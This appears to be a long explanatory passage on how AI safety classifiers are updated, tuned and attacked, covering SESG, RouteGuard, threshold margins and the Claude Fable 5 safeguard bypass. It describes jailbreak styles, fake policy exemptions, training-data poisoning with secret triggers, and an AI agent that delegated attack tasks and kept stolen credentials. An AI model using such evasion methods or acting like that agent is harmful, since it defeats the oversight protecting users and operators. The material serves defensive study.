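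The papers on SingGuard, DynaGuard, LPG and Jev-Guard contain little evidence about how well the guards resist people who deliberately try to get past them. SingGuard's largest fully tested version caught 92% of attacks in a collection that includes harmful requests split between a picture and a text that each look innocent. LPG reached an F1 of 96.4 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Both tests use fixed collections, so no attacker could react to the guard's verdicts.

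Hu and colleagues ran Jev-Guard with an AI agent on 64 tasks containing attacks. They could check 48 of the tasks for partial violations and found none. But they also found none without a guard, so the experiment can't show that the guard prevented anything.

Attackers might also try to disguise part of a message as policy. The guard receives both the developer's rules and the user's message as text, and it is trained to follow whatever rules apply. A user could therefore include a sentence that looks like a rule, such as an exemption for teachers. Llama Guard 2 showed a related weakness in tests by Peng and colleagues, missing an attack once the message included a claim that it was safe. A guard that has learned to apply exemptions may be easier to fool in this way, and developers should test for this before relying on one against misuse.

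## Running the update cycle in production

However a developer changes a classifier, someone has to notice the threat first and test the result afterwards. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, used to do all this by hand for the guardrail it sells to businesses. Its staff found the attack, labelled new examples, then retrained and released the guardrail. They could handle three or four new threats a month. Since April 2026 the company has used SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a group of language-model-based programs that do most of the work between noticing a threat and releasing a repaired guardrail.

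The guard is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless. Ming and colleagues followed it through six updates. People are involved only to confirm that a threat is real and to take over if SESG fails to repair the guard.

### Noticing and confirming a threat

Sangfor relies on people to find new forms of attack, because jailbreaks vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. Its staff collect new attacks from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Sangfor mostly learns about new kinds of content to block from customers, for example when a bank finds that the guard lets through requests for help with gambling.

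SESG also calculates a novelty score, which is meant to find harms that nobody has reported yet. It turns each conversation *x* into an embedding *φ*(*x*), the list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the *k* most similar examples in the training data, with *k* = 10. The score is the average distance to them:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ (1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x′*))), summed over the *k* nearest training examples *x′*.

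The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and gets smaller as the meanings diverge, so a familiar conversation has a cosine near 1 and a score near 0. The score measures unfamiliarity, not harm. If the bookshop's guard had only handled conversations about novels, a question about a football result would get a high score, and so would one about the shop's new café.

SESG scores each training example by comparing it with the rest, then sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. Even if live traffic looked just like the training data, about 1% of it, or 10,000 conversations in a million, would exceed the threshold. That is too many to read, so SESG groups similar conversations and sends the staff only groups with at least 30 members. The staff decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise.

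A minimum group size of 30 works well for gambling, which many people ask about, but badly for rare and severe harms. If three people ask for help with a weapon in a way the guard has never seen, their requests will be too few to form a group. A developer worried about such cases would need a lower minimum for dangerous subjects and more people to read the results.

Once the staff have confirmed a threat, they put together at least 30 examples and a description of what counts as harmful. For gambling, they distinguished text that helps someone bet or cheat from text that discusses or discourages gambling. This step takes about two hours and is probably the most important in the cycle, because SESG generates and checks thousands of examples according to the description, and a flawed description would affect all of them.

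### Writing and choosing the examples

SESG then generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. It uses three language models to write them, partly for variety and partly because a single model refuses too many of the requests.

If the threat is a new form, a model works out rewriting rules from the confirmed examples, much as in generating variants of observed attacks. It then applies the rules to plainly worded requests from a store of over 100,000. For one of the six threats, a jailbreak that puts harmful requests into classical Chinese, the rules introduced archaic vocabulary, replaced explicit terms with allusions and sometimes added a literary setting. SESG also rewrote harmless requests this way to teach the guard that classical Chinese is not in itself a sign of harm.

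If the threat is new content, the models imitate the confirmed examples, and every harmless example is close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. A harmful example might ask how to size bets in baccarat, and a harmless one how to help a brother who can't stop playing. If the harmless examples were about cooking and travel, the guard could classify them all correctly while blocking any mention of gambling.

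Closely related texts, such as a betting guide and a warning against betting, are hard to label. A model asked only "Is this harmful?" tends to flag both or clear both. SESG therefore gives the checking model the staff's rule for separating harmful from harmless text for this particular threat.

The next step is to choose examples according to the mistakes of the current guard. SESG runs the guard on each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. If there are *H* hard and *E* easy examples with a given label, the number it keeps is

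*H* + min(*ρH*, *E*),

where *ρ* is 0.5 for the label that the guard handles better and 0.25 for the other.

Another of the six threats was role-play, in which users wrap a request in a fictional scene. The guard's main mistake here was blocking harmless requests. The published totals imply that about 1,104 harmless and 570 harmful examples were hard. SESG would then have added 276 easy harmless and 285 easy harmful ones, for a total of 1,380 harmless and 855 harmful examples. Training still focused on the main mistake, but it included more harmful examples so that the guard would still recognize harmful role-play.

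Without the easy examples, the F1 score fell from 98.4 to 89.4 on role-play and from 98.6 to 90.1 on gambling. Training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well as SESG's selection, scoring 98.5 on role-play and 97.3 on gambling. The selection therefore mainly saves computing time, and the savings add up because every later update reuses the same examples.

### Retraining and the release rule

For each update, SESG trains a fresh copy of the base model, rather than the current guard, on all the examples it has kept so far, including the new ones. The weights from a failed update therefore don't carry over to the next version. What happens then depends on the new version's F1 scores.

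- If it scores at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on every earlier threat is at most 5 points below the current guard's, SESG releases it.
- If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new examples and starts again.
- In all other cases, SESG trains it further by rewarding correct verdicts, with a larger penalty for missing harm than for blocking a harmless request, and tests it again.

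After two failures, the staff take over.

A clear rule like this stops anyone from releasing a poor version under time pressure. But F1 combines both kinds of error, so the rule doesn't limit either one separately. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard could score 95 while blocking 10.5% of the harmless requests if it catches every attack, or while missing 9.5% of the attacks if it blocks nothing harmless. A bank whose customers often have innocent reasons to mention gambling would want a separate limit on false positives.

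The rule also allows slow decline, because it compares each version only with the one before. A guard could lose 5 points on an old threat in each of four updates, 20 points in all, and pass every time. This didn't happen in the six published updates, but a fixed minimum score for each old threat would prevent it.

### What the updates achieved

An update took about 16 hours. Staff spent two hours on confirmation, and SESG took five hours to write the examples, three to check and select them, and six to train the guard on eight high-end processors. Two of the six updates needed the additional reward training, which brought them to 24 hours. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. These figures exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat, so they cover only part of the exposure window.

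Fifteen new threats appeared between April and June 2026, and SESG closed 14 of them. It failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text for models to learn from), and staff had to take over. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the training data were poor. Attackers could exploit this weakness by choosing such a language, but they would still need one that the protected model understands. A developer could therefore probably get better examples by having the protected model, or an equally capable one, write them.

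Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the threats. The table gives the guard's F1 score on each.

| New threat | Just before its update | Just after its update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about who owns a territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| False advice that could cause injury | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
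| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

(Sangfor's categories of harm follow the content rules of the place where its customers operate, which is why they include political claims that other developers might leave alone.)

Every update worked against its target threat, but the scores just before each update show that training on one threat gave little protection against the next. The guard's score on requests written in mathematical symbols was 58.0 at the start and only 68.7 after five updates for other threats. The reward training in the fifth update lowered that score from 73.2 to 68.7, while raising the scores on all five threats the guard had already been trained on. SESG made the guard much quicker to repair, but it doesn't seem to have made it much more robust against new kinds of attack.

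The threats also differ in an important way that the F1 scores don't show. The next table compares Sangfor's March 2026 guard with the versions produced by the gambling and role-play updates.

| Threat | Harmful requests caught, before | After | Harmless requests blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 42.58% | 98.88% | 17.79% | 1.50% |
| Role-play | 97.38% | 97.70% | 66.87% | 1.71% |

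The guard let through more than half of the harmful gambling requests. It caught nearly all of the harmful role-play requests, but only by blocking two thirds of the harmless ones as well. This is likely because gambling questions look like ordinary conversation, while role-play looks like many known jailbreaks. A developer who assumed that every new threat means missed attacks would have trained the guard on more harmful role-play, and would probably have made it block even more innocent users. This is a good reason to check whether the guard is missing harmful requests or blocking harmless ones before writing any training examples.

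An obvious weakness of the evidence is that the developers tested their own product. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the company built the main test sets from its customers' traffic. The researchers have released these sets, so outsiders can check the results. They also tested the final guard on three collections of attacks rebuilt from published research, where it scored between 92 and 97. However, all of these collections are fixed, and no attacker had the chance to respond to the updated guard.

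Some of the improvement was also Sangfor's guard catching up with an existing model. Qwen3Guard-8B, a larger guard that anyone can download, scored 93.4 on the classical Chinese jailbreak without any update, while Sangfor's guard started at 72.7. However, Qwen3Guard-8B scored only 21.2 on the false territorial claims.

### An anomaly detector misses ordinary wording

AdaptiveGuard updates itself when a prompt lies far from its training data, so the first step doesn't need a person. When Ming and colleagues ran it on the same six threats, its detector never triggered on two of them, false territorial claims and dangerous advice. AdaptiveGuard ended with F1 scores of 18.8 and 70.1 on these. One example of the first kind is a question about hot pot that presupposes a false territorial claim. The wording is ordinary, so the detector did not flag it.

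The detector reacted to the other four threats, but it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. The researchers gave AdaptiveGuard all the examples anyway. AdaptiveGuard sometimes finished its update sooner than SESG, but its scores, between 86.4 and 94.5, were lower than SESG's on every threat. SESG's developers ran this comparison, but AdaptiveGuard's failure on plain wording follows from its design, so an independent test would probably find the same failure.

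Yang and colleagues built the detector to catch strange-looking jailbreaks. They reasoned that guards are trained mostly on ordinary language, so an encoded or heavily reworked prompt should stand out. They trained the detector on 17,176 known jailbreak prompts as examples of unusual input. They limited the ordinary prompts to fewer than 100 characters to match the short questions a toll-road company receives. This limit may have made long jailbreaks easier to spot by length alone.

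SESG's novelty score compares meanings, so in principle it can find new content written in plain words. The results above don't show how well it does so, because each update began with a threat that people had already confirmed. For now, customer complaints seem to be the more dependable way to find such content.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

SESG judges only single requests or single exchanges, because they make up most of Sangfor's traffic. Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) recounts another example from an Anthropic report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent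 handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that misuse of a company's own account is similarly hard to spot, since requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time.

A small calculation shows why it helps to look at requests together. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as other users do. One such request raises the probability that the account is an attacker's from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is no reason to block anything. After *n* independent requests of this kind, the odds are

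2<sup>*n*</sup> to 9,999.

Ten requests give a probability of about 9%, and twenty give 99%. In practice the evidence is much weaker because the requests aren't independent. For example, a toxicologist may send all twenty for the same innocent reason.

To make this kind of comparison, a developer has to store conversations for a while. Many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic discarded their data immediately. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep data for 30 days from customers using its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many of these customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models on these terms.

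Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which went into public beta in November 2026, is Anthropic's compromise. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems search the records for patterns of misuse. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep the records for 30 days and that the software occasionally runs 15-minute scans. If a scan finds something, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert. The customer decides what to do, and Anthropic's staff can't see the conversations.

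The monitoring looks for both deliberate misuse and AI agents that go beyond their instructions, but it has some gaps. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) notes that on Anthropic's own platform the arrangement covers requests through the main programming interface, but does not automatically extend to data that other features store, such as uploaded files and managed agent sessions. The alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, so the customer's staff may struggle to tell a real case from a false alarm. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how much misuse the system catches.

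In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined signal.

Privacy makes the update cycle harder here. Anthropic does not use the stored data to train its classifiers, and its staff can't read what set off an alert. The company may therefore learn that someone has attacked a customer without getting the examples it needs for a repair. It would have to get them elsewhere, perhaps from its own testers or from a customer who chose to share them. In Sangfor's cycle, by contrast, an update can't begin until the staff have at least 30 examples.

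### How updates make a guard forget

A guard stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. If a developer trains it only on gambling, the changes to those weights may damage what it had learned about explosives. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Retraining on all past data is the most direct remedy, and it worked well for Sangfor. The score on each threat ended no more than 0.6 points below its level right after that threat's update. None of the six general safety benchmarks ended more than 0.3 points below its starting value, though one fell by four points after the gambling update before recovering. The published release rule covers only the earlier threats, so even a larger fall on a general benchmark would not have blocked a release.

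Each update adds between 2,000 and 2,800 examples to the roughly 200,000 that Sangfor started with, so training takes longer each time. At a rate of fifteen threats every two months, a year would bring 90 threats and about 180,000 to 250,000 more examples. That would roughly double both the training data and the six-hour training time. This is manageable for a guard of this size, but a developer with a much larger guard might have to start leaving old examples out.

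Changing only a few of the weights, as AdaptiveGuard does, takes less computation and causes less forgetting than changing them all. Yang and colleagues also trained one guard on ten types of attack in a row. It caught every test example of each type. When they stopped training on each attack as soon as the guard caught 95% of it, the guard caught 98% on average. They conclude that the guard remembers earlier attacks, but as they describe the test, they measured each attack right after the guard had learned it and did not retest earlier ones. The result therefore shows that the guard could keep learning new attacks, but not whether it still caught the earlier ones.

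In May 2026, Mo and colleagues proposed RouteGuard, which has five small specialist classifiers, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router, another small language model, selects which specialists, if any, should check each conversation. To cover a new kind of threat, the developer trains a new specialist and leaves the others unchanged, so they can't forget what they learned earlier. Only the router needs retraining, on a 20% sample of the data from all the areas.

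The experiment introduced the five areas one after another and compared RouteGuard with single guards trained on each new area in turn. The single guards got worse at naming the type of harm as new areas arrived, while RouteGuard held up better. Freezing the specialists therefore worked better than sequential training, the method most prone to forgetting, but the experiment didn't test whether it is also better than retraining on everything.

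A different experiment allows a rough comparison of the two. The best single guard trained on all areas at once scored 70.5 on average across the types of harm, and the largest RouteGuard scored 71.0. They were practically equal at telling safe from unsafe conversations. So if a developer has the resources to retrain on everything, specialists add little accuracy on familiar data. Their advantage is that adding one takes less work and leaves the other specialists unchanged.

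The router is the weak point because it is the only part that changes with every update, and all the specialists depend on it. If the new version stops sending chemistry questions to the specialist for physical harm, that specialist becomes effectively useless, even though its weights haven't changed. A developer who uses this design still has to rerun the old tests on the whole system after each update.

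### False positives that add up

A developer might avoid forgetting altogether by adding a separate filter for every new threat and leaving the old ones alone. A request then has to pass all of them. Mistaken blocks then add up as they do for a guard that reads a long policy. With *k* filters that each wrongly block a share *e* of harmless requests, independently of one another, the total share blocked is

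1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The table shows the result for two error rates.

| Number of filters | Each blocks 0.05% of harmless requests | Each blocks 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0.75% | 7.2% |
| 90 | 4.4% | 36.3% |

Sangfor faced 15 new threats in two months, which would be 90 a year at that rate. If each threat needed its own filter, keeping the total at 0.5% of harmless requests blocked would limit each filter to about one in 18,000. Measuring such a low rate requires a very large sample of harmless traffic, so a developer could easily add filters that each look perfect in testing but together annoy a lot of customers.

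Assuming independence usually overstates the total. Filters for related threats tend to block the same harmless requests, and if they all blocked exactly the same ones, the total would stay at *e* however many filters there were. The total can also be slightly higher than the formula gives, up to *ke*, if no two filters block the same harmless request. Filters for very different threats are probably closer to this upper limit, because a gambling filter will rarely block the same harmless questions as a chemistry filter.

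RouteGuard combines its specialists' outputs in the same way. It counts a conversation as unsafe if any specialist that receives it flags a violation. The router sends most harmless conversations to no specialist, which keeps *k* small for ordinary users as long as it routes their conversations correctly.

A single retrained guard gives only one verdict, so errors don't add up like this. It can still become stricter with each threat it is trained on, and SESG's main protection against that is its use of borderline harmless examples. On the two threats with published error rates, the updates reduced mistaken blocks. However, the general benchmarks report only F1, which doesn't show how much ordinary traffic the guard now blocks. A developer should measure that rate after every update and compare it with a fixed limit, so that a series of small increases doesn't go unnoticed.

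### Tainted training examples

Research published in 2026 showed that tainted examples can make a retrained guard fail in ways an attacker chooses. A system that learns from live traffic is an obvious target because attackers can write some of that traffic. Under SESG's novelty score, for example, anyone who sends 30 similar, unusual requests may create a group large enough to reach Sangfor's staff. If the staff mistook harmless questions about a competitor's product for a new harm, the next version of the guard would block that product's customers.

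Human confirmation is the main defence. Ming and colleagues say they keep this step, although it slows every update, because it makes the system hard to poison. Spending two of the 16 hours on it seems reasonable. But the staff see only the initial examples, not the thousands that SESG generates from them, so missing one cleverly chosen example may let in many copies of the same flaw. It would make sense for the staff to read a random sample of the generated examples too, although this would lengthen the update.

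Knowing where an example came from helps a developer judge whether to trust it. Thirty reports from 30 long-standing customers deserve more trust than 30 messages from accounts opened yesterday, and an example from a public forum may have been put there for the developer to find. A developer should record the source of every example it keeps. If a source turns out to be hostile, the developer can then remove every example that came from it, along with any variants generated from those examples.

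The tests need protection as well. Sangfor keeps the examples that trigger an update out of the test set, so the guard can't score well by memorising them. But if the test set comes from the same traffic as the training data, an attacker can taint both, and the guard will score well for behaving wrongly. Part of the test set should therefore be older than the suspected attack and closed to outsiders. Even these precautions won't reveal a guard that fails only when a request contains a secret phrase, because no ordinary test will include that phrase.

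If a bad version gets through anyway, the developer can go back to the previous one. Sangfor's practice of training from the base model makes this simple, since the flaw isn't in the older weights. But it may still be in the stored data. SESG trains each new version on everything it has kept, so tainted examples would return with the next update unless someone deleted them first. Going back also reopens the gap the update closed, so the developer needs a stopgap, such as blocking exact copies of the known attack, until a clean version is ready.

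## Moving the threshold: safety margins and the case of Claude Fable 5

The fastest way to update a classifier is to move its threshold, which takes no new examples and no training. If a new attack scores just below the threshold, lowering the threshold will stop it as soon as the new setting is live. But the new threshold applies to every other request too, so the developer has to decide how far to lower it.

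### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose that a request is harmful with probability *p*. Let *C*<sub>fp</sub> be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *C*<sub>fn</sub> the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking the request costs (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>fp</sub> on average, and allowing it costs *pC*<sub>fn</sub>. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pC*<sub>fn</sub> > (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>fp</sub>, which rearranges to

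*p* > *C*<sub>fp</sub> / (*C*<sub>fp</sub> + *C*<sub>fn</sub>).

If the bookshop thinks giving away an ending is four times as bad as refusing an innocent question, its chatbot should block when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a developer thinks helping with a weapon is 9,999 times as bad as refusing a harmless question, the threshold falls to 1/10,000, or 0.01%.

At the second ratio, blocking everything can be as good as blocking nothing. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, blocking everything stops 999,900 harmless requests, which count as one unit of harm each. Blocking nothing lets through the 100 harmful requests, which count as 9,999 units each, so the totals are equal. A developer who can't yet tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones may therefore have good reason to block nearly all of them, at least if one in 10,000 or more is dangerous.

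The rule requires the probability that a request is harmful, and a classifier's score usually isn't that probability. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives a request a score of 0.99. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful in actual use, the true probability is about 1%, even if 0.99 would be exactly right for the training mix.

Nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed weapons request is than a mistaken refusal. Sharma and colleagues avoided the question by setting a limit on false positives. The limit still implies a judgement about how bad each error is, but a developer can use data to check whether a classifier stays within it.

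Sending a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it reduces both the harm of a mistaken block and the benefit of a correct one. If a mistaken block then does a tenth as much harm, the threshold in the weapons example falls from 0.01% to about 0.001%. But blocking a harmful request then prevents only the extra help the stronger model would have given, which is little if the weaker model is nearly as useful to an attacker.

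### Better classifiers and better thresholds

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. The next table illustrates this with two invented classifiers whose scores follow bell curves of equal width. The average harmful request scores two standard deviations above the average harmless request in the weaker classifier, and three in the better one.

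| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed by the weaker classifier | Harmful requests missed by the better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 25% |
| 5% | 36% | 9% |
| 10% | 24% | 4% |

A developer with the weaker classifier can only choose among the thresholds in its column. If that classifier blocks 10% of harmless requests instead of 5%, the share of harmful requests it misses falls from 36% to 24%. The better classifier gives almost the same protection, missing 25%, while blocking only 1% of harmless requests.

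Lowering the threshold also does little against new content. If the bookshop's classifier gives a question about a football result the same low score as one about opening hours, no threshold will block the first and allow the second.

### A threshold for each request

A service with many kinds of customer doesn't need a single threshold. *OpenGuardrails*, a paper that Wang and Li (2025) published in October 2025 with an open-source guard of the same name, lets whoever sends a request choose the threshold and the categories of harm to check. The guard's first word is either "safe" or "unsafe". If *z*<sub>safe</sub> and *z*<sub>unsafe</sub> are the raw scores it gives these two words, the probability of harm is

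*p* = exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>safe</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>)),

and the guard blocks if *p* is at least *τ*, the chosen threshold. The paper suggests values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, labelled low, medium and high. These labels are easy to misread, because the lowest threshold blocks the most.

Results in the same paper show why one setting rarely suits everyone. Qwen3Guard-8B has a strict mode that blocks borderline content and a loose mode that allows it. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, it scored an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another collection, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two collections probably had different standards for what counts as harmful, and each mode matched only one of them.

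If *p* were a true probability, a threshold of 0.3 would make sense when a missed harm is about 2.3 times as bad as a mistaken block, and 0.7 when it is less than half as bad. These thresholds may be reasonable for swearing on a writing website, but a service guarding against weapons misuse would need one far below 0.3.

### The wide margin at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of vetted partners because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Stricter safeguards made Fable suitable for public release. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

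A safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose, and Anthropic made Fable's much larger than at any earlier launch. The classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. When a classifier triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

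That average doesn't reflect biologists' experience, since nearly all their sessions would have triggered the safeguards. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, researchers, developers and security specialists reported many false positives within hours. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the weaker model answered the question "What is protein?" the day after the launch, although the same question worked normally soon afterwards. The article judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

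Anthropic said it had expected the frustration and gave two reasons for blocking so much biology. Its tests showed that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon substantial help that they couldn't get elsewhere, and skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Some legitimate research also involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The alternative to blocking so broadly was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while the classifiers improved.

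A developer can reasonably start with a wide safety margin and narrow it later. Users complain about mistaken blocks, so the developer will soon find out if the classifier is too strict, but may never learn what got through if it is too lenient.

But users can complain only about interventions they can see. At launch, Anthropic also planned to lower the quality of answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. Critics objected that this would interfere with legitimate research and that users couldn't tell whether an answer had been weakened. The following evening, Anthropic announced that it would instead openly switch these users to Opus 4.8.

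### The bypass and the export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, which for Fable's users had the same effect as setting the threshold to zero.

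The bypass got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic called this minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this view, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous capabilities beyond it.

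A wide margin helps keep disguised harmful requests blocked. A harmful request far enough above the threshold stays blocked even in disguise, like the spam messages that Dalvi and colleagues studied, and lowering the threshold puts more harmful requests that far above it. A disguise that lowers a request's score slightly may then let through only requests that were close to the threshold and probably harmless.

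Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this particular report gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique, which someone could have used to look for harder vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its announcement doesn't set out the government's reasoning. Officials might understandably have worried, because the safeguards were all that separated the public from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without them, and outsiders had got past them within three days.

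After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
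| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs | Allow |

By these definitions, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was low-risk. The demonstration code is harder to categorize, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and doesn't make an exception for exploits that weaker models can write. The classifiers were meant to stop this type of request, so Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depends on how much the code would help an attacker.

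### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against the technique. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also gives the 99% figure, but it comes from Anthropic. The figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the export controls had applied to a model whose original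 safeguards the government's own testers rated highly.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more. Programmers make up much of Fable's user base, so even a small increase could affect many people.

The repair may also have kept little from attackers in this case. Fable now blocks the technique and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found capable of identifying the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same answer. The repair makes more sense as a way to stop people from using the technique on Fable to find vulnerabilities that are harder to find.

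### Narrower biology rules

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced Fable's biology classifier. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related transfers to a weaker model fell by about 85%. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the weaker model for biology.

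The change mostly benefited people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors with clinical questions. It may have resolved the immunologist's complaint about cancer terms. Fable still transferred questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

Anthropic titled its announcement *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, while The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Both descriptions could be right. Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which would reduce both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed questions. It also says it moved the boundary so that fewer harmless questions are blocked, which on its own would let more harmful ones through.

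The false negative rate would show which effect was larger, but the announcement doesn't include one. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. The fall in transfers doesn't show which effect was larger either, because harmful requests are too rare to affect it much. Suppose the old classifier blocked 200,000 of a million biology questions, including all 100 harmful ones. Blocks would fall by 85% if the new classifier blocked 30,000 questions, including all 100 harmful ones, and by 85.05% if it blocked 29,900 and missed all 100.

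Developers have good reason not to publish everything about a classifier's weaknesses, since attackers would read it too. But attackers would learn very little from a single overall rate measured on a fixed set of harmful questions, and publishing it would let outsiders judge whether the August classifier was as protective as the one it replaced.

### Fewer blocks with each version

Two more versions followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced the September version, which was partly a response to customers' complaints. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that addressing customers' concerns could become a standard part of model releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. The figures for that version below come from Help Net Security's *Claude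 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Update | Reported fall in blocks or transfers | What Anthropic reports about missed misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, August | Biology: about 85% | The classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research |
| Fable 5.1, September | Cybersecurity: about 60% | Tests found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
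| Fable 5.2, November | Cybersecurity: about 60%; biology: about 40% | The safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic measured these figures on different products, so multiplying them would not give an exact total. They still suggest that Fable now blocks only a small fraction of what it blocked in the summer. The evidence includes percentages for harmless requests but only general statements about missed misuse.

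The September figure also combines a change in the rules with a change in the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic says in one passage that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users of its programming tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a decision to allow searching for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had partly blocked, while still forbidding users to write exploits. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the new rule, but permitting more requests doesn't make a classifier more accurate, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier got at applying a given rule.

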